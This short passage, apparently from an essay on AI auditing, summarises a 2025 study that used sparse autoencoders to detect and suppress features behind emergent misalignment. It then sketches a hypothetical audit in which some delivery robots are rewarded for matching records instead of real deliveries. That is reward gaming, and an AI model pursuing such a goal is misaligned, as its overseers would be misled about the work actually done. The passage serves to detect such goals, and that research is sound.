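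With many reference models, researchers can check whether an internal difference separates models that behave differently. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active when fine-tuning made a model misaligned. The activations of the most relevant features on a single prompt were enough to tell the study's aligned models from its misaligned ones. Suppressing such features also reduced misaligned behavior, which makes it more likely that they were part of the cause.

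An auditor who wanted to apply this to goals would need reference models that pursue different things but behave alike on ordinary prompts. She could train delivery robots in places where the records often don't match the real deliveries, rewarding half the robots for the records and half for the deliveries. After confirming from their behavior that the two groups pursue different outcomes, she could look for an internal difference between them and test it on robots she had not used to find it. If the difference also appeared in robots trained with another algorithm, she could be more confident that it reflected the goal rather than the training method.
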